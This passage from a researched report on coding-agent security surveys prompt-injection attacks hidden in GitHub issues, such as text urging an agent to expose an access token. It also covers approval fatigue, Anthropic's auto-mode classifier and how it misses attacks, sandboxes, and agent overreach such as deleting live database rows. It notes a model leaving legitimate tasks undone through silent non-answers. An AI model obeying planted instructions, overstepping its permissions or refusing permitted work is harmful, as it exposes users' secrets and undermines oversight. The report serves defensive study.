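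The attacks were rare but targeted. Nineteen were in the repositories of six large technology companies, and nine named the target agent's own tools or output fields, so the attacker had studied the project first. The most common aim, in 19 cases, was to steal secrets. One ordinary-looking bug report for Google's Gemini CLI contained hidden text telling the agent that checks for duplicate reports to expose an access token. Another 16 attacks tried to make the agent do work for the attacker, though 11 of these were copies of one issue from one account. The last eight tried to forge the agent's verdict, for instance by claiming that an issue had already passed review.

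Some of the 43 may be security researchers' tests, since six sent data to services that researchers favour. The count is also a lower bound, because the models that did the first sorting may have missed attacks and the method excludes anything visible, such as a title like the one in the Cline attack.

Nakibly and Babo then replayed the 43 attacks against five recent models, three from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. Each model played the kind of agent the attack had targeted and gave a single response. The tools were mocks that recorded the model's requests without executing them. Four models never carried out a planted instruction. The fifth, OpenAI's small and fast gpt-5.6-luna, carried out eight of the 43 (19%), one of them only in part. Seven of those eight targeted issue-sorting agents. This matters because a small, fast model is the natural choice for a job that runs on every new issue.

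Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs, which stopped the attack but left the legitimate task undone. It also returned no answer in six runs after the researchers removed the hidden text.

The four clean scores are good news about these particular attacks, but a replay can't show what a determined attacker would achieve. The planted texts were fixed, and most were written before the newest models existed. A real attacker can see a refusal and try again, as Rehberger did with Devin. Even if the 43 attacks were independent, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%, and an attacker can easily open another issue. The replay scored multi-step attacks only on their first step, and real projects may use older models or different safeguards. The replay also left out the instruction that Claude Opus 4.5 obeyed every time in Khan's tests, so how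 the newer Claude models would handle it is unclear.

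## Whether coding agents can act safely without close human review

Meta's Rule of Two requires the riskiest agents to have approval from a person or another reliable check. Human approval only helps if the person notices a problem. In August 2026 Anthropic argued that people usually don't, and announced that it would use a classifier to evaluate most of Claude Code's riskier actions by default.

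### What each kind of review can stop

A developer can approve an agent's plan before the work starts, approve single actions along the way, or read the finished code.

Approving a plan is a good way to catch a misunderstood task, but it is less effective against planted text because the developer often approves the plan before the agent has read much. For the date bug, the plan might be to read the issue, correct the leap-year code and run the tests. That plan is sound, but the agent sees the planted text only when it opens the issue, after the developer has approved the plan. The approval protects the developer only if software then holds the agent to the plan.

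A permission prompt comes at a better moment, since the developer can refuse an upload before any data leaves, but the developer has to work out what the command would do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, which tells the reviewer less than a plan or a preview of the changed lines would. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a project's setup script, which looks routine but allows whatever code the script contains to run. Of the 290 reports of agents mishandling files that the paper collected, weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. A few reports involved both.

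Reviewing the finished code can catch a backdoor before anyone merges it, but it can't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending out a key or deleting a database. Those actions may also leave no trace in the code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than the rest, perhaps because heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. The survey relies on self-reports, and its sample isn't representative.

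### Approval fatigue

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical guards for the same agent. One interrupts the developer five times, and the developer reads each request. The other is stricter and interrupts hundreds of times, but it gives a worse result because the developer's attention runs out. After three hundred harmless requests, the developer approves a malicious one out of habit.

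Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve those too. The rejection rate doesn't show that people spot danger in plans, since a developer may reject a plan for being clumsy. The ways people avoid the prompts are better evidence of fatigue. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and about half of active command-line users have written a rule that pre-approves shell commands, often one broad enough to allow almost any command.

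Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely participants checked an agent depended on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. The researchers warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness rather than a real preference. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some relied on automated review by a model, and some wrote rules in advance. Writing rules in advance blocked the least overreach. Most of the overreaching actions went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them.

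### Anthropic's case for auto mode

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans on 14 August 2026. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, though scripted runs still started in Manual mode.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the feature's early version, from spring 2026. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project folder, without any check. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go to the classifier, which is a language model. A fast first pass, tuned to err toward flagging, allows or flags each action, and a slower pass reviews the flagged ones. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code hands control back to the user.

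The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the web pages and issues the agent has read or the agent's explanations. In the date-bug example, the attacker's paragraph could sway the agent but would never reach the classifier, which would receive only the user's request to fix a bug and the agent's attempt to upload a file of keys. A separate filter scans incoming content and warns the agent about anything that looks like an attack.

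This design is sensible against data theft but weaker against a hijacked agent that writes a flaw into the program, because edits inside the project skip the classifier. Somebody still has to read the code to find that flaw.

The early classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

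For the August announcement, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task in a test environment. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission prompt. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked it 937 times (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone stopped 800 and the person alone stopped 6, which is enough to fill in the rest:

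| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and an ordinary reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which supports the argument about fatigue. But even early on they missed about five in six, so asking people less often would not be enough, at least with prompts of this kind.

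The setting was artificial. The testers had none of their own projects or credentials at risk, so they may have been more careless than a developer who did. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. The study used one conspicuous command per session. A real attacker would try to disguise the command, and the study can't show how well the people or the classifier would do against a disguised one.

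Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 flagged by its safety systems. A model graded the harm in each session and the extent to which the user had asked for it. Serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or type of work. The flagging may also have worked differently in each mode. The comparison agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence.

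All of these results come from Anthropic's tests of its own product, though it did bring in Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the classifier with synthetic examples. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't apply to everyday use.

### What zero successes in 720 attempts can show

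Anthropic's strongest claim is that its models resisted every prompt injection attack in a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside company. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode, for a total of 720 attempts on each model. Anthropic had not had access to the scenarios.

A run of 720 failed attacks doesn't establish that the success rate is zero. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of 720 straight failures is (1 − *p*)^720, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.4%. So with 95% confidence, the test rules out only rates above roughly 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − (1 − 0.004)^1000).

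The real upper limit is higher, because ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent attacks. If every run of a scenario always ended the same way, the test would amount to 72 observations, and the same calculation would give an upper limit of about 4%. The real limit is probably between that and the earlier figure.

This is why Willison distrusts products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, writing that "in web application security 95% is very much a failing grade". Elsewhere Willison says the same of 99%, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. The argument depends on attackers being able to retry easily. Planting text on GitHub is easy, though the November 2026 count of hidden attacks there suggests that few people were trying at scale. A classifier that is not secure by Willison's standard can still be much safer than the alternative of relying on a tired developer.

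The Trajectory Labs test also provides little evidence that auto mode helps, because the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of the good result. With permission checks bypassed, the latest Claude models succumbed to only 0.09% of the attacks on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, and a fall from two to zero could easily be chance. In OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol succumbed to 19.03% of attacks with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, Codex's counterpart to auto mode, so the extra check clearly mattered there. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published, so the 5.83% figure may already have been out of date.

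Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model. No attacker spent weeks probing the newer models and the classifier together, adjusting the text after each refusal.

### Two tests with higher success rates

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports on a public competition in which attackers could adjust their approach. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In the coding scenarios, 2.51% of attempts succeeded. Across all scenarios, the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

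These were mostly models from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the ones developers use now. The rules also favoured the attackers in some ways. Attackers could read the conversation up to the point of attack, they knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and the organisers had asked vendors to switch off any extra filters. But an attack usually counted as a success only if the agent's closing message also hid it from the user, so some attempts that triggered the harmful action must have counted as failures.

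Successful attacks kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that the participants were running out of ideas. Only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, yet participants still beat it in 13 of 37 scenarios. As Willison's argument predicts, a low success rate per attempt still left a fairly high chance that someone would eventually succeed.

Dziemian and colleagues also took attacks that had succeeded against one model and tried them on others. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on other models, but none of the sampled attacks that had beaten the weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. This counts partly in Anthropic's favour, since Trajectory Labs developed its attacks on a strong model, and such attacks tend to transfer well. But the Opus 4.5 attacks transferred well to weaker models, whereas Trajectory Labs was targeting newer and probably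 stronger ones. Its zero successes are therefore weaker evidence than if it had built the attacks for those models.

In August, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a different danger in *Beyond the Payload*. They planted data-stealing code in copies of 20 real projects and asked agents to do ordinary jobs there. Codex with GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, ran the planted code in 8.6% of bug-fixing attempts and 45.5% of attempts to run the project's tests. An agent told to run tests tends to treat the test files as something to run rather than inspect. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions produced more warnings but no clear drop in successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run.

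Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 did better, at 6.6% overall. But the published list of runs shows that it completed none of its tasks in that condition, while Codex completed 37%. Unless that is a recording error, Claude Code may have been safer partly because it did less of the work.

This study shows that an agent's safety can vary fivefold with the task it is given, which a single overall rate doesn't show. The agents ran with all approvals off, so the study doesn't test auto mode, whose default rules treat running code from an outside repository as suspect. It also isn't purely a test of prompt injection, since the harm was in the project's own code.

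### Sandboxes and what still needs a person

In August 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison 2025). Models have become much harder to hijack since then. A year later Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he wants more independent confirmation. He also wants a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools they could use to do harm.

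Rehberger reached a similar conclusion after reporting that attacks on Claude Code in auto mode succeeded 60–80% of the time, though Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the samples were small. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox, restricting their network access, monitoring them and keeping credentials out of their reach, advice that Willison endorses. A sandbox still limits what an agent can do if the model follows planted instructions.

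*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how such limits affect both attacks and legitimate work. It tested six coding agents, all using the same model (GLM-5.2), on 23 tasks with hostile material in the environment, and switched security settings on and off. Cutting off the network reduced successful attacks from 57.1% to 0.8%, but lowered the agents' score on the legitimate work by 24.5 percentage points. A read-only mode lowered that score by 34 points. Blocking particular commands lowered it much less, but an agent could sometimes reach the same forbidden result another way. Approving everything automatically raised attack success from 29.2% to 95.6%. That setting uses no classifier, so the result shows the danger of bypassing permissions, not of auto mode.

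The main argument against relying on sandboxes alone is that they prevent agents from doing some work. Anthropic calls them safe but demanding to maintain, because each new capability must be configured and any task that needs the network weakens the isolation. Many developers will presumably allow network access the first time an installation fails. Willison has been working with the research lab Prime Radiant on one way to make isolation more practical, an "external sandbox" pattern in which the agent stays outside the sandbox that runs its code.

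Anthropic's August announcement still recommends that people using auto mode check Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems. The Claude Code team also reviews critical changes to its own product by hand, and relies increasingly on automated review for the "outer layers", according to Willison. Both practices are consistent with the experiment, which compared the classifier with people clicking through routine prompts. It didn't test engineers carefully examining a single important change, and nothing in Anthropic's data suggests that they would do as badly as those people did.

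Willison predicted that 2026 would bring "a challenger disaster for coding agents security", referring to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after NASA had become used to flying with a known fault. On 8 August, Willison still considered the prediction unresolved and hoped the rest of the year would prove it wrong. The Cline attack in February showed how such a disaster might begin, but it did not become one because its payload was harmless.
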